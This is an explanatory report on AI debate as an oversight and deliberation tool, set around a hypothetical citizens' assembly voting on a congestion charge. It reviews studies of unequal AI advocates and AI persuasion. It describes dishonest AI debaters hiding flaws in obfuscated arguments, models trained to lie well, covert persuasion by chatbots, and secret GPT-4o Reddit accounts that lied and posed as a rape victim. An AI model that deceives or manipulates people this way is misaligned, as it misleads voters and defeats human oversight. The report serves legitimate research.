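That calculation assumes that the judges' mistakes are random, and people's mistakes often aren't. If most residents wrongly believe that the buses are already full at rush hour, an advocate can use that belief as the one false step in its argument. Its rival will point out the false step, but the residents will accept it anyway. Asking more residents who share the belief doesn't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is reliably wrong about some questions. Carro and colleagues cite later theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, which finds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might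 reduce the risk.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The rules also require debaters to use reasoning that they can write out in steps a person could check, and that their opponents can repeat. Much expert knowledge doesn't take this form. A model may have learned from thousands of examples that a forecast is implausible without being able to derive the correct forecast.

A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, a long chain of plausible steps with a flaw that the honest debater can't locate in a reasonable time. For example, the advocate against the charge might forecast that a third of the shops in the centre will close, using 10,000 assumptions about individual shops and their customers. Its rival knows from other cities that the figure is far too high, but each assumption looks reasonable. Questioning the advocate that produced the forecast might not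 help, because it may not know where the error is either.

If only one assumption is wrong and the honest advocate names one at random, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the wrong one. Otherwise, the residents check a sound step and conclude that the honest advocate was bluffing. It could talk about the other cities instead, which might well persuade the residents. But they would then have to weigh one whole argument against another, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

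The human experiments provide little evidence about how serious this problem is. Of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, only 4%, or about one debate, were hard for an attentive judge to follow. There is much less room for obfuscation in a debate about a short story, where a few lines of text usually settle the question, than in one about a 400-page economic forecast. Elasky and colleagues describe a newer design, prover–estimator debate, that is meant to reduce the danger, but they don't test it in their experiments.

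### Questions of value

These results don't transfer directly to the question the residents have to vote on. A lie may be harder to defend than to refute, but people can disagree about a congestion charge without anyone lying. One advocate can argue that shorter journeys for thousands of people justify the cost to a hospital cleaner, and the other can argue that they don't, without either saying anything that a certified quotation could show to be false.

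Brown-Cohen and colleagues' mathematical theory has the same difficulty. It treats human judgement as a single source that gives each question an answer, or at least a fixed probability of each answer. But two residents may think carefully for a year and still disagree about what the cleaner's money is worth. At best, a debate could help each of them reach the view they would hold after all that thought, and they could still disagree.

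Values also have to be weighed together, while debate is designed to focus on one disputed point. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater can win by finding a single flaw in the opponent's case. That suits a proof, where one false step ruins the result, better than it suits a policy. Even if the advocate for the charge has exaggerated the benefit to shops, the case from air quality may still be strong enough to justify it. Irving and colleagues suggest having one side summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they are unsure whether this works when the considerations don't simply add up. They also ask whether debate could lead people to give up mistaken moral sentiments, and say someone could easily doubt this while believing that debate works for telling cats from dogs. Michael and colleagues list political and ethical questions among those they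 didn't test.

When a motion has no right answer, researchers can record who won and what the audience thought of each side. *This House Debates AI* does this for Oxford-style debates, which are competitive debates with set speeches for and against a motion. Meta's Llama 3.1 won 51.2% of its debates against experienced human debaters and ranked sixth of the 21 competitors by average score. Raters generally scored the AI higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on most measures of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

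A small lead in presentation therefore didn't produce many extra wins. This is mildly reassuring for an assembly, although Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and newer models may be stronger on substance too. The result also looks modest beside the experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters. This may be partly because six turns leave less room to overwhelm an opponent with claims, but the two studies also used different models and measured different things.

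Debate can still help with the factual parts of the congestion question, such as what happened to traffic or shop rents in other cities. On the evidence so far, residents would be right about these much more often if the advocates could show them records that both sides accept.

### Two copies of one model

In nearly all the AI debates with human judges and known answers, a model argues against a copy of itself, which keeps the two sides equally skilled. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies its opponent can't refute. Debates between unequal opponents therefore need separate evidence.

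Copies of the same model also share its mistakes. If a model has learned the wrong figure for the traffic reduction in London, the copy on the other side has learned it too and won't correct it. Models from two suppliers might catch more of each other's errors, but they would no longer be equally skilled.

Using copies of the same model may also exaggerate the advantage of truth. Developers train their models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues caution that debate might work less well with models that are willing to deceive. The debater with the wrong answer may lose partly because it is reluctant to lie or lies clumsily, as GPT-4 did when it had to lie alone. A model may also argue more persuasively for an answer it agrees with, as Carro and colleagues found with moral dilemmas, and on factual questions it will usually agree with the correct answer. In either case, a campaign could reduce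 the advantage of truth by training its advocate to lie well.

The best evidence that some of the advantage would remain comes from Michael and colleagues' experiment with human debaters. Nobody had trained the debaters to be honest in a debate. Most had competitive debating experience, and a leaderboard ranked them by how well they defended wrong answers. Judges still found the right answer 84% of the time, but they could see verified quotations from the story.

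## Does hearing both sides cancel the stronger advocate's advantage?

Hearing both sides probably shrinks the stronger advocate's advantage without removing it. Equally skilled advocates roughly cancel each other out, but a clearly better one usually keeps some of its lead after its rival replies. The evidence is indirect, drawn from AI judges, election campaigns and murder trials, because researchers don't seem to have measured how far ordinary people's opinions move after hearing two AI advocates of deliberately unequal skill.

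### The missing experiment

The closest studies don't test advocates of unequal skill against each other. Hackenburg and colleagues measured gaps in skill carefully, but every persuader, human or AI, argued without an opponent. Carro and colleagues put two AIs in front of human judges, but both were the same model.

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) includes unequal AI advocates and human judges. Three student volunteers each read 50 debates between a smaller and a larger version of Meta's Llama 2 and picked a winner. They agreed with the study's earlier verdicts 81% of the time. But the students were judging who debated better, not deciding their own view on a public question. A resident can think that the advocate against the congestion charge argued better and still vote for the charge.

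In the earlier example, the advocate for the charge moves residents 10 points when they hear it alone, and its rival moves them 7 points the other way. Suppose that swapping the advocates' sides has shown that the whole difference is due to skill. A proper experiment in which residents hear both could then find one of three patterns.

| Pattern | What the residents do | Change in support for the charge |
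|---|---|---|
| Full cancellation | Discount whatever either side gained through skill | 0 points |
| Net effect proportional to the gap | Give each case some weight, and the better-argued one more | Up to about 3 points |
| Dominance | Largely ignore the weaker case | Close to 10 points |

The proportional pattern can produce net effects of different sizes. If the two sides' effects add up, the charge gains 3 points. If each reply halves the effect of the other side's arguments, the charge gains 5 points and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 1.5. In both cases, doubling the gap in skill doubles the net effect.

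### When both sides are equally well argued

The best evidence for cancellation from AI studies comes from an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 presented both sides of a proposal to some participants. Their odds of then taking the conservative side were 1.03 times those of people who had no conversation. On a proposal that would otherwise split people evenly, about 51% would take the conservative side after hearing both sides, compared with 68% after hearing only a conservative advocate and 39% after hearing only a liberal one.

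The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.84 to 1.27, which corresponds to 46% to 56% on the same proposal. The upper end is just past 1.25, which Aldahoul and colleagues treat elsewhere in the study as the smallest effect worth detecting. So a balanced conversation has little or no average effect, though a small one remains possible.

This result can't show what happens when skill is unequal, because one model wrote both cases. There was also no rivalry, and a chatbot summarising two positions has no particular reason to look for flaws in either. Residents could also have moved in opposite directions, each towards the position they already favoured, and still produced an average of zero.

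People can also hear opposing messages one after the other. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for a conspiracy theory, and people's belief in the theory rose. A corrective debriefing then lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

A rival advocate might not do as well as the debriefing did. The debriefing came last, from the people running the study, and the AI had no chance to answer it. It was also accurate, which seems to have mattered in this experiment. When GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% when it argued for them. Still, the debriefing result shows that a skilled advocate's gains can be reversed, at least soon after they are made. A useful next test would be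 whether a weaker advocate does better when it has the last word.

### Unequal AI advocates before AI judges

Debates between unequal AIs are common when the judge is also an AI. In one such tournament, run by Khan and colleagues, the stronger debaters won well over half their debates, with each pair debating both sides. If hearing both sides cancelled differences in skill, every debater would have won about half.

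The more capable judges separated the debaters more sharply. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) reports a similar result from seven tournaments, each with the same four debaters and a different AI judge. Six judges ranked the debaters in the same order. The seventh and weakest, Mistral 7B, couldn't tell them apart. Unequal advocates can therefore look evenly matched because the judge isn't following the arguments.

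Argument length may explain some of the apparent skill in Khan and colleagues' tournament. In a smaller tournament, they told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and ratings rose with the word count. The opponent's reply evidently didn't remove the benefit of writing more. They concluded that their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was biased towards long arguments, and they imposed strict word limits in the main experiments.

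We can estimate how unequal skill would affect human judges' accuracy by applying the Elo formula to their results in debates between equally skilled opponents. Khan and colleagues' debates were about short stories, and Carro and colleagues' were about little-known technologies. Suppose one debater were instead 100 Elo points better than the other.

| Questions | Equal debaters | Better debater has the right answer | Better debater has the wrong answer |
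|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 88% | 93% | 80% |
| Little-known technologies | 58% | 71% | 44% |

On the stories, most judges would still choose the right answer if the worse debater defended it, but on the technologies most would choose the wrong answer whenever the better debater defended it. These are projections, and they assume that a given gap in skill has the same effect on both kinds of question. Human judges may also be less affected than AI judges by the difference between a good debater and a very good one.

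If the better debater has the right answer half the time, though, overall accuracy falls only from 88% to 87% on the stories and from 58% to 57% on the technologies. Unequal skill could still do harm that these averages hide, because a city votes on its congestion charge once, and the result could depend on which side had the better system. If one side can always afford the better system, the errors in its favour won't average out over many votes either.

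### Unequal AI lawyers

The most detailed study of unequal advocates, Suttle and Lillis's *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. In every case at least one of the real judges had dissented, so competent lawyers could defend either result. Four AI advocates (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each wrote arguments for both parties. The researchers then randomly drew one argument for each party, each from a different advocate, and asked AI judges to decide the case. They ran about 24,000 such trials with 20 versions of AI judge.

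Each advocate argued both sides, assigned at random. Across all pairs of advocates, the better one won most verdicts with every judge, from 58% to 70%. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, won between 63% and just over 90% of verdicts against GPT-4o, the weakest.

Hearing both sides clearly didn't fully cancel the stronger advocate's advantage, but that advantage didn't decide every case. Most judges consistently preferred one party in more than half of the 15 cases, whoever was arguing. Even a 90% win rate doesn't prove that the weaker argument had no influence. A judge who weighs both arguments carefully but finds the same advocate's slightly better almost every time will give that advocate almost every verdict, so small differences in quality become large differences in results. An assembly would probably be less lopsided, because 100 residents with different jobs and values won't all find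 the same argument slightly better.

Suttle and Lillis also gave the judges an argument from only one side, always against the verdict the judge had reached without any arguments. Comparing the two set-ups shows the effect of adding the second advocate. The table covers five of the judges.

| Judge | Changed its verdict after a one-sided argument | GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-4o | Changed its verdict when the two sides swapped order |
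|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 72% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 76% | 90% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 75% | 72% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82% | 63% | 58% |

A single advocate could change GPT-5 nano's verdict 82% of the time, but with both sides present, the stronger advocate had only a modest lead. This was probably because the verdicts were close to random, rather than because a rival protected the judge. More than half of them changed when the same two arguments came in the opposite order (last column). DeepSeek-chat was about as easy for a single advocate to sway, but it could apparently identify the better of two arguments, and it nearly always sided with that one.

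A skilled advocate's lead can shrink because the audience weighs both cases well or because it can't weigh them at all. If residents in a trial run split evenly after hearing two unequal advocates, the organisers should repeat the debate with another group and reverse the speaking order. A large change in the vote would mean the even split wasn't a sign of careful judgement.

Suttle and Lillis tested whether the right material helps a weaker advocate catch up by giving the advocates a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. The advocate's identity then had slightly less influence on 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the changes was statistically significant. When a model with the summary argued against a copy of itself without it, the copy with the summary won between 51% and 68% of the verdicts in each of the eight match-ups. The summary seemed to help GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1. A shared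 briefing pack would therefore probably help the weaker side of the congestion debate a little but leave most of the gap in place.

Making more arguments did not reliably help an advocate win. The advocate with more separate arguments won 59% of the time when one version of the small model Qwen3-8B judged, but only 43% when one version of Gemini 3 Pro did. In one-to-one conversations, people change their views more when an AI makes more claims. It would be useful to know whether this still holds when a rival can point out that half of the claims are trivial. These results hint that it depends on how discerning the audience is.

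It is unclear how far this applies to people. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments for the same party and say which would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance would produce. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. If people miss some of the differences that affect AI judges' rankings, the gap between two advocates may be smaller in front of residents than in front of a panel of models.

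### Campaigns and courtrooms

Political scientists have tested how people respond to arguments of unequal strength, though without AI. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, asked adults and students about limits on urban growth and about a hate group's right to hold a rally. They ran a pretest to find which frames, or ways of presenting an issue, people considered strong. On urban growth, protecting open space was a strong argument for limits, and economic cost was a strong argument against them. A weak argument against limits was that the policy was too complicated for voters to decide.

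They then randomly assigned people to see different combinations of frames. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly offset each other, which fits the result from the both-sides chatbot. When a strong frame met a weak one, the strong frame prevailed, and repeating the weak frame did little to help it. In some conditions the weak frame pushed people towards the other side, so an advocate that chooses a bad argument may do worse than one that stays silent. These results for strong frames against weak ones are the clearest human evidence for dominance.

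However, a frame's strength isn't quite the same as an advocate's skill. Any supporter of growth limits could use the open-space argument, so its strength is part of the case. The advocate's skill lies in choosing which frame to use. An advocate for the congestion charge that talks about administrative efficiency when it could have talked about children's lungs has chosen a weak frame over a strong one. Two competent AI systems would probably both find the strong frames, so the residents would see something closer to Chong and Druckman's even contests.

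Evidence from election advertising supports the proportional pattern. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied races for offices from president to state treasurer between 2000 and 2018. They compared places on either side of the borders between television markets, where similar voters see different amounts of advertising for each candidate, and followed the same places over time. Candidates gained votes where they had more of the advertising, so rival advertisements didn't cancel out when they were unequal in number. This was mainly because the advertisements changed whom people voted for rather than whether they voted.

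The effects were much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential ones. Aldahoul and colleagues cite a similar pattern in experiments on single advertisements, which moved vote choice by an average of 2.3 points in lower races in 2018 but only 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Voters usually know less about candidates for state treasurer than about presidential candidates, so they have less to weigh against an advertisement's claims. Most residents probably know similarly little about the design of a congestion charge.

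Evidence from advertising may still overstate the danger to an assembly. A campaign that buys twice as many advertisements reaches some voters who never see the other side's, and part of its advantage comes from those voters. In an assembly, everyone hears both advocates. Chong and Druckman also found that repetition mattered little, which suggests that the volume of messages matters less once people have heard a good argument from each side.

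In a criminal trial, both sides speak, and the people deciding have to listen. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied murder cases in Philadelphia, where about one in five defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer got a public defender and the rest got a private lawyer appointed by the court. The assignment was close to random, so the two groups should have faced similar evidence. Compared with the appointed private lawyers, public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%, the probability of a life sentence by 62%, and expected time in prison by 24%.

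The same prosecutors' office opposed both groups, so the difference must come from the defence. Having lawyers on both sides, strict rules of evidence and high stakes did not cancel it. But besides addressing the jury, defence lawyers find witnesses, hire experts and negotiate pleas, and the court-appointed lawyers in Philadelphia had low pay and little support for that work. The study is therefore stronger evidence about preparation than about eloquence. The equivalent in the congestion debate is an advocate that never looked up what happened to traffic in other cities, rather than one that described it dully.

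### Why a rival might be enough

There is a good theoretical argument that rivalry can make differences in skill harmless. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) imagine a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the result. They know all the relevant facts and can leave some out, but they can't state false ones because the decision-maker can verify whatever they say.

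Even a single interested party may have to reveal everything if its audience is suspicious enough. Suppose the residents know that ten cities have tried a charge, and the advocate for the charge presents results from six. The residents assume that the other four went badly, because otherwise the advocate would have shown them. If one of those results was merely mediocre, the advocate is better off revealing it than letting the residents assume it was bad. The same reasoning applies to the other three, until only the worst result is missing and the residents can guess what it was.

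Few residents will reason like this, or know how many cities to ask about. A rival advocate can make up for that. Suppose the residents have seen the six good results and are about to approve a charge that they would reject if they knew about all ten. The advocate against the charge will reveal the other four. If the missing facts had favoured the charge, the advocate for it would have revealed them. As long as the two advocates have opposite goals, one of them always gains by revealing what is missing. The residents then make the decision they would have made with all the facts, without having to reason about either advocate's motives.

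The advocates don't need to be equally eloquent for this argument to hold. The rival only has to produce the four missing results, and in the model a clumsy presentation works as well as a brilliant one. Hearing both sides would then fully cancel the stronger advocate's advantage, but only if each side can reveal what the other hides and the audience can check what it hears.

A much weaker advocate may be unable to reveal what its rival hides. It might not know about the four cities, might not see why they matter, or might mention them in the middle of a long paragraph about parking. The poorly chosen quotations in Khan and colleagues' debates showed that access to the evidence isn't enough.

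A gap in the number of claims each advocate makes could have the same result. Suppose Hackenburg and colleagues' unrestricted AI, which made about 37 claims per conversation, debated the slowed version, which made about 12. If the slowed version used every claim to answer one of its rival's, 25 claims would go unanswered and it would have made no case of its own. It could do better by answering only the two or three claims that mattered most, but a weak advocate may not know which those are.

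Audiences may not be able to check claims even when the advocates are equally persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If listeners had been discarding false claims, we would expect the number of accurate claims to be the better predictor. A rival can help by contradicting a false claim, but residents who can't check either version have to judge which advocate sounds more reliable, and that will probably be the more skilled one.

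Certified evidence helps with this, but it doesn't necessarily help the weaker advocate. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the stronger debaters tended to use long, genuine quotations, while the weaker ones more often repeated themselves or made quotations up. Checking would therefore have exposed the weaker debaters more often. Some AI judges also gave weight to quotations that had failed the check, even though they were told to trust only genuine ones.

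A more recent theory does not assume that rivals want exactly opposite things. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) models a person who consults several AI advisers, none of which shares the person's goals. Competition between the advisers can serve the person almost as well as a perfectly loyal adviser would, if some weighted mix of the advisers' goals comes close to the person's own. For example, a resident who cares about both clean air and cheap journeys would meet this condition with one adviser devoted to each. In simulations, competition reliably made the person better off when the condition held.

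The condition concerns the advisers' goals. In the model, each adviser pursues its goals as well as possible, so the theory doesn't cover an advocate that has the right goal but argues badly. The condition can also fail when both advocates are excellent. If one cares only about air quality and the other only about motorists' costs, no combination of the two represents a resident who mainly cares whether the council can be trusted with the camera footage. Adding advisers with different goals makes the condition easier to meet, but making the existing two more skilled does not.

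## Would an advantage measured in experiments matter in a real assembly or vote?

A gap in skill between two AI advocates would probably change a much larger share of the votes in an assembly than in a citywide referendum. Experiments measure how an AI affects people who are listening to it. Few voters ever listen to one, but members of an assembly have agreed to. They also get time, discussion and human experts, which most experiments lack, and nobody has measured how much these reduce the more skilled advocate's advantage.

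### Eight weeks with an everyday chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's minds while they use it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota took part. For four weeks, the voters used it for everyday tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly split them into three groups for another eight weeks.

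In the covert group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The control group used the same chatbot without those instructions. The third group did too, but at the end each member also had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view, as in a standard persuasion experiment.

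Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 0.5 points. The researchers also counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Per 100 people, the covert chatbot won 1 extra vote, which could be chance, and the open conversation won 21.

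The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue about basic income, even though Velez and colleagues chose the subject because it touches on jobs and money. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it. That share reached 60% after the researchers gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested topics to discuss. Ordinary users would probably encounter the subject less often, since the researchers were also paying people to have at least ten conversations a week.

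Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Adjusting for people who never encountered the argument doubles the covert effect to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to raise basic income within a day of the final survey, the adjusted effect was 0.14. Taken at face value, these figures split the tenfold difference among three causes of similar size: many people never encountered the argument, its effect had worn off for many who did, and a passing mention persuades less than a whole conversation. The covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income when it raised the subject, compared with 212 for the open advocate. The split is rough because people's own choice of topics determined who had a recent opening.

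Repeating the argument didn't make up for keeping it brief. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for it later heard it more than twice as often as people with few, but their views didn't shift any more than the others' did.

The setting may also affect which side has the advantage. The chatbot inserted arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it, and its arguments against often began by conceding the benefits. Its covert effect was larger on opponents (0.057) than on supporters (0.022), though that difference could be due to chance. In the open conversation, supporters moved more (0.42, compared with 0.22 for opponents). If the reversal is real, a position that does well in passing remarks may do worse when people discuss it openly.

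### How quickly the effect fades

Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with expert human persuaders, asked 2,782 of the listeners for their views again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers registered plans in advance for the original experiments but not for this follow-up.

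The small effect that remained months later helps to show that the original effect was real. People who had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so for that long.

Two measurements can't show when most of the effect disappeared, but a test that Velez and colleagues ran before the main experiment gives some idea. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later.

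If the residents vote on the congestion charge the same weekend they hear the advocates, nearly the full effect will remain. After a three-week break, perhaps half or more will remain, and after ten months perhaps a seventh. But the vote will stand even if residents return to their old views six months later, and by then the cameras will already be installed.

A delay would not necessarily improve the decision, because residents may forget a sound argument about air quality as quickly as a misleading one about shop closures.

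### Why AI persuasion is hard to find in public life

We see little sign in public life of the persuasiveness AI shows in experiments. Tadepalli and Simon think this is because experiments remove the main obstacle, which is getting people to listen. Tadepalli reports that one campaign in the 2026 American midterms got replies from only 1.7% of the voters its chatbot texted. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters texted. Simon cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The AI figure includes the cost of reaching people, which remains even though AI has made the conversations themselves very cheap.

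Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who did about 90% of the spending, performed worse than the polls had predicted. But seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking with an AI, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Foreign influence operations provide stronger evidence. OpenAI's first report on the subject covered five operations that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

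Alternatively, it may be too early to judge. CBS News reported that campaigns were still experimenting with AI text conversations in the midterms. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists influence attempts already under way, including extremist recruitment and the use of false identities to help state-linked workers get jobs at Western companies. It adds that these cases don't show how effective the influence is.

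In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional. But Linch also thinks experiments may understate what the models can do. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts changed minds more successfully than 98% of users, whereas paid raters in an OpenAI test had put the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a victim of rape. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders in the near future.

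The Reddit result supports Linch's point about hidden ability, but it also fits Tadepalli and Simon's explanation, because people who post on that forum are asking others to argue with them. They disagree mainly about how often AI will have such an audience, and an assembly provides one.

### From a referendum to an assembly

Suppose the congestion charge went to a referendum of 100,000 evenly divided voters. At the midterm campaign's rate, about 250 of them would have a long conversation with an advocate. Suppose half of those 250 opposed the charge and half supported it, and each talked to the other side's advocate. If the advocate for the charge won over 21% of the opponents, as the open conversation about basic income did, and its weaker rival won over 14% of the supporters, the charge would gain about 9 votes on balance.

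In an assembly of 100 evenly divided residents, everyone would hear the advocates, and the same gap in skill would gain the more persuasive advocate three or four votes. Both figures assume that people vote straight after listening. The assembly figure also assumes that each advocate keeps its full effect after the other has replied, so it is probably too high. Even so, 3 votes in 100 is more than 300 times the share of 9 in 100,000.

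More voters might talk to an official advocate that the council had advertised than to a chatbot that texted them unprompted. But people seldom ask AI for this kind of help. Velez and colleagues note that in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. They add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that their views tend to be the hardest to change. A randomly selected assembly includes many people who would never have asked a chatbot about politics.

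An advocate's advantage in an assembly can also affect a much larger vote. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a small group of citizens hears advocates for and against a ballot measure, then prepares information for the whole electorate. In a 2014 review of a proposed ban on growing some genetically engineered plants, 20 citizens heard three advocates for the ban and two against it over four days. Persuading a few of those citizens might affect what thousands of voters read.

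### What jurors made of their witnesses

No study has put a strong and a weak AI advocate before an assembly, but researchers have watched citizens deal with human witnesses of varying ability. In 2013 and 2014, 47 people in three Scottish towns sat on citizens' juries, which are small assemblies, to consider onshore wind farms. Each jury had 15 to 18 members and met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart. On the first Saturday, it heard one neutral witness, two who favoured wind farms and two who opposed them. Each witness spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and took questions. On the second, the jurors deliberated without the witnesses.

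For *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (2020), Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues interviewed all seven witnesses who took part in the juries, five of them twice, and compared the juries with nine other projects on energy and the environment. The witnesses varied in presence, storytelling and delivery, which affected how true their evidence seemed to the jurors. Their ability to answer questions also affected this, especially when witnesses contradicted one another. One witness thought it unfair that industry groups could produce "slick presentations" that voluntary groups couldn't match.

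Roberts and colleagues nevertheless believe that deliberation helped the jurors look past the performances. In their questions and discussions, the jurors concentrated on learning facts and clearing up points they hadn't understood, rather than on emotional reactions. This is less reassuring when the advocates are AIs, because AI seems to persuade mainly by making many factual claims. Jurors who ignore charm and concentrate on the facts may be concentrating on what makes AI persuasive.

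The study also can't show how many opinions a good presenter changed. The researchers didn't randomly assign strong and weak witnesses to each side, and the juries had to agree on principles for deciding about wind farms rather than vote for or against them. *Involving communities in deliberation* (Roberts and Escobar, 2015) describes two patterns of opinion change across the three juries, although all three had the same task and many of the same witnesses. Local circumstances may be one reason. Aberfeldy already had a wind farm nearby, Helensburgh had a proposal for one, and Coldstream had neither.

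### Questions, discussion and human experts

Questioning is a good test of human witnesses because they may be badly prepared or get flustered. Several of the Scottish witnesses told Roberts and colleagues that they hadn't expected such demanding sessions. An AI advocate will always have a fluent answer, and if jurors take fluency as a sign of truth, questioning could increase the stronger advocate's lead. People in the one-to-one experiments could ask the AI anything, but they barely noticed when it was making things up.

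Putting the same question to both advocates should work better. Roberts and colleagues recommend having several witnesses answer as a panel, because this helps jurors examine conflicting evidence. If the advocate for the charge says that traffic fell by a third in another city and its rival says it fell by a tenth, the residents at least know which figure to check.

Discussion lets residents combine what they know. A shopkeeper can describe her customers to people who have only heard a forecast about them. But Roberts and colleagues cite research showing that the information participants receive influences their opinions more than anything else in the process. If that is right, a skilled advocate will have had most of its influence before the discussion starts, and residents may then repeat its claims to one another.

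People can check those claims if they have time. Between the two Saturdays, the Scottish witnesses answered leftover questions in writing, and the jurors took home a handbook of published information. On the second Saturday, two of the organisers acted as "information officers", who could refer back to the handbook and the witnesses' evidence when a misunderstanding was affecting the discussion. Several jurors would still have liked more time. Jurors hearing AI advocates would probably need more, because a system that can make 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can easily make more claims than 100 residents can look up.

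Human experts are probably the most useful addition, since they can recognise a false claim about traffic that residents would accept. But they won't settle every argument. The Scottish jurors found the neutral witness helpful, but they and the other witnesses questioned his neutrality. Experts are hard to recruit. The organisers approached 25 people to find seven witnesses, two-thirds of the candidates said they had no time, and most of those who took part said they probably wouldn't do it again. Organisers who can't find enough witnesses may be tempted to use AI advocates instead, leaving nobody present who could catch the AI's mistakes.

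## What could persuasive parity mean?

Persuasive parity means that rival advocates have equal persuasive strength, which can be understood in at least four ways. A council could give both advocates the same inputs, match their skill, make them equally effective on the audience, or only ensure that each argues well enough that nothing important goes unsaid. Depending on the choice, the congestion charge could get from 50% to 76% of the vote. Equal skill is the easiest to defend, because organisers can apply it without deciding which side deserves to win. It also needs a minimum standard, since two equally bad advocates would otherwise satisfy it.

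### Four definitions

In the earlier example, advocate A is 100 Elo points more skilled than advocate B, and the charge has a case advantage of another 100 points. The charge therefore gets 76% of verdicts when A argues for it and B argues against it.

Under equal inputs, both sides have the same model, speaking time, word limit and research budget. The organisers can check this without consulting residents. If each model argues both sides equally well, the charge gets 64% whether the council chooses A or B. But A's win rates against B would be the same if the two cases were evenly matched and A's developer had trained it specially to argue for road pricing. The charge would then get 76% if A argued both sides and 50% if B did, so the council's choice of supplier could shift 26 votes in 100 even if it followed the rule perfectly.

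Equal inputs can also help one side more than the other. Three hundred words may be plenty for the simpler case against the charge but too few for the case in favour. A research budget that lets opponents interview every shopkeeper on the high street may not cover the traffic forecast that supporters need.

Equal skill means that each advocate wins half its debates against the other, averaged over both positions. The charge keeps its case advantage and wins 64% of debates. But this definition can miss a model's leanings. Against a copy of itself, the specially trained A wins 76% of debates when arguing for the charge and 24% when arguing against it, which averages 50%. Organisers would have to compare A with other advocates to notice its leaning.

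Equal effect means that both advocates move the audience equally. Because the charge has the better case, its advocate has to be 100 points less skilled than its rival, which makes the vote 50–50. The council could arrange this by having B argue for the charge and A argue against it. As in a handicap race, where faster horses carry extra weight, the result would be closer, but the audience would learn less about which side has the better case.

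On questions of fact, equal effect would defeat the purpose of the debate. When Khan and colleagues had equally skilled AIs debate short stories, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time. To make the two answers equally successful, the researchers would have needed a much better debater for the wrong answer, and the judges would then have been right only half the time.

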